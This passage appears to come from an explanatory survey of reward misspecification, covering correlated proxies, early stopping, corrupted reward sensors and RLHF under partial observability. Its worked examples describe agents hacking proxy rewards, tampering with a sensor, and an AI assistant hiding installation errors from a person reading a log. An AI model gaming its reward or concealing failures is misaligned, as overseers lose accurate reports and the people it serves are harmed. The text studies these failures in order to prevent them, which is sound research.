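Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a weaker guarantee, based on how designers choose proxies. Designers usually choose them with some ordinary behaviour in mind. When people drive normally, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves.

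A high correlation does not prevent this. Suppose the device's base policy chooses among three tracks:

| Track | Share of plays | Pleasure | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Lively | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Piercing | 0.1% | −5 | 2 |

The correlation between the signal and the reward is as high as 0.91 because the base policy hardly ever plays the piercing track. A device that maximises the signal plays only that track, and the listener's average pleasure falls from 0.49 to −5.

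The remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is calculated by squaring the new policy's share of each state and action, dividing by the base policy's share, adding up the results and subtracting 1. Always playing the lively track has a χ² of about 1, and always playing the piercing one has a χ² of 999. With a penalty of 0.25 × χ², the device plays the lively track 99.6% of the time and the piercing one 0.4%, for an average pleasure of 0.98.

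A short calculation shows why this works. Let g be the gain in the signal over the base policy, in units of the signal's standard deviation under that policy. Measured in the same way, the gain in true reward is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The first term is the gain that the correlation predicts. The second term limits how much the part of the reward unrelated to the signal can fall, and it grows as the policy moves away from the base. With the penalty, g² and χ² are almost equal, so the device is sure to gain about 0.91 standard deviations. For the piercing track, g is about 3.0 and χ² is 999, so the formula allows a loss of 10.4 standard deviations, which is the loss that occurs.

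Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of their answers, usually uses a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This penalty limits the growth of the track's share less strictly, because the best policy under it multiplies each track's share by an exponential function of that track's signal. In the example, average pleasure never exceeds about 0.81, whatever the weight on this penalty.

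The usual RLHF penalty also compares only the actions that two policies choose, whereas the penalty proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues compares the states they reach as well. If the device turns up the heating once in the morning, its actions for the day barely change, but the listener spends the day in a hot room. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF, and it prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in all four.

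A designer can estimate r without trying anything risky by asking the listener to rate tracks while the device follows the base policy. But with 400 ratings, there is a 67% chance that the piercing track never comes up. The designer would then find a perfect correlation and see no need for a penalty.

### Stopping before the reward falls

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain when to stop by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points form a solid with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the angle between two directions is a form of the STARC distance described earlier.

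Suppose three tracks have true rewards of 6, 9 and 0 and signals of 9, 6 and 0. The device starts by playing each a third of the time, for an average reward of 5. The change that raises the signal fastest is to replace the third track with the other two, mostly the first. This also raises the average reward, which reaches 7.2 when the device plays the first track 60% of the time and the second 40%. Since the third track is no longer played, the device can then raise the signal only by replacing the second track with the first. This lowers the average reward, which falls to 6 when the device plays only the first track.

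The angle between the true reward and the signal is about 38° here. If the designer knows that it is at most 38°, the device can work out when to stop without observing the reward. The true reward cannot fall while the device moves within 90° − 38° = 52° of the signal's direction. The first change follows the signal's direction exactly. The second is at 71° to it, so the device stops at 7.2. Stopping is safe but can forgo reward. If the signal had been exactly right, stopping would have given 7.8 instead of 9.

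Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. As optimisation increased, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

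The researchers' blog post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* drew an objection from John Wentworth, who argued that real proxies fail because they stop being even approximately right in new situations. When the British paid for dead snakes, for example, people began to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle between two rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, however rarely they occur. Two rewards can therefore look alike under familiar behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. A small enough angle would rule out surprises like snake farms, but a designer who has seen only familiar behaviour cannot know that the angle is small.

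Without early stopping, even a small error in the proxy can lead to the worst possible policy. In the earlier example from Marklund and colleagues, an unpleasant state lies on the way to a valuable goal. With the same numbers as before, if the proxy is 93% true reward and 7% expected future return, the policy that maximises it stays in the unpleasant state for ever.

They also show how such a proxy can arise. People often judge a short clip of behaviour partly by what they expect to follow it. If a learner trained on comparisons of single steps assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clip, it learns the expected future return instead of the reward.

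### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to keep the average true reward above a safety threshold v. Let u be the best average that the agent could achieve by maximising an unrelated reward, counting negative true rewards as zero. Let p be an upper limit on the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. The proxy then needs at least

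D(v, u) / p

bits, where D(v, u) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. For v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer has to convey at least 2.3 million bits. The number is so large because many of the outcomes that the proxy identifies as safe will be out of reach, so it has to identify many others.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is the weakest part of the argument. Similar outcomes usually have similar values, so a designer could describe the values of many outcomes at once and might need far fewer bits.

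Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy that contains arbitrarily little information can help an agent do better than it could with none, if a strong enough penalty keeps the agent near its starting policy. They suggest that designers could also keep updating the proxy as the agent acts, which the theorem about fixed proxies does not cover.

### Signals that the agent can corrupt

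An agent may also be able to interfere with the sensor. If the device's vibration can shake an electrode loose and produce the highest possible reading, the agent will learn to make the device vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models such cases as decision processes in which the agent observes a false reward in some states.

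Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result, which Armstrong and Mindermann adapted for human behaviour, shows that if any reading may be false, every policy could incur at least half the largest possible regret. The agent learns about each state only from the reading in that state, so it cannot distinguish an excellent state from one with a faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues also find that ordinary methods still do badly under strong simplifying assumptions, even when they try to allow for false readings.

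One remedy is to let the agent check a state's reward from other states. Suppose at most q states give false reports, and the agent can learn about each state from at least 2q + 1 states. Most reports about any state are then correct, so the majority report gives that state's true reward. With q = 2, for example, the agent needs five reports, at least three of which will be right. The music device could ask the listener about yesterday's session today, when the electrode is no longer loose. This would not help if the device could also influence today's answer, because the limit on false reports has to come from outside the data.

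The other remedy is to choose at random among states with high readings. Suppose 100 states have readings of at least 0.9, and at most ten of those readings are false, with true rewards of 0. An agent that picks the state with the highest reading may get 0 every time. One that picks at random from the 100 gets an average of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This works only if false readings are a small share of the high ones.

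### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can give misleading feedback even if nobody interferes with them, because they often see only part of what an agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. In their model, a person sees some observations, forms beliefs about what happened and judges the agent by the return they expect under those beliefs. The learning algorithm assumes that the person saw everything, so it maximises how good the behaviour looks to that person.

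In one of their examples, an AI assistant tries to install software, and a person judges the attempt from a log. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a failure that the assistant hides is worth −5. An attempt is then worth 1 on average if the assistant leaves errors visible and 0.5 if it hides them, while not trying is worth 0. Successful attempts look the same in the log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors.

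If the log is empty, the person assigns probability q to the assistant having hidden a failure and otherwise assumes it did not try, so they value an empty log at −5q. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5q = 3 − 2.5q. This is more than 1 whenever q is below 0.8, so the assistant learns to hide errors unless the person is very suspicious.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant can install a program silently, which is worth 5, or install it with a long log the person would rather not read, which is worth 4. If the person sees no output and thinks there is only a 60% chance that the program was installed, they value silence at 3, so the assistant learns to produce the log.

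Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the person overestimates a policy's returns, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the corresponding average underestimate. The policy then appears to have a return of

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where J is its true expected return. Deceptive inflation means having a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than a reference policy. Overjustification means having a lower E⁻ and a lower J.

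They prove that if RLHF produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look optimal, the learned policy must show at least one of these behaviours relative to the truly optimal one. The theorem assumes that each sequence of events always produces the same observations. The proof follows from the equation. Since the learned policy has a lower J but a higher J_obs, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

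A designer who knows what the person believes after each observation can interpret the feedback correctly, but the feedback may still fit more than one reward. Suppose that after seeing a successful installation, the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant was hiding errors. Their feedback reveals only the average value of a success, 0.9a + 0.1b, where a is its value without hiding and b its value with hiding. If the true values are both 6, the feedback fits a = 5 and b = 15 equally well, and an assistant that adopted those values would hide errors.

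In general, two return functions produce the same feedback if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the person's beliefs after every observation. If returns that come from a reward function can differ in this way only by a constant, the feedback determines the return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the recovered return.

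Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that was given the person's beliefs in four simulated cases. The ordinary version never found the optimal policy, while the other found it in three cases. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attribute the success to luck.

Because nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests describing those beliefs by a smaller set of features that matter to the person. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot cares about clean floors and broken dishes. One photograph makes them think the floor is clean and nothing has broken, so they rate it 3. Another makes them think the floor is clean but a dish has broken, so they rate it −2. A designer who knows these beliefs can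 infer that a clean floor is worth 3 and a broken dish −5, even if the dish was actually intact.

The owner's beliefs can be inaccurate as long as they are varied enough. If no photograph ever made the owner think that a dish had broken, the ratings would contain no information about how much a broken dish reduces the reward. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the return if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person believes they have seen.

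The designer still needs to know the person's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can replace the exact one if it can represent every return function and set of ratings that the exact model allows, and its own features meet the same condition. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain features that translate into the person's own. They have not tested this preliminary proposal in experiments.
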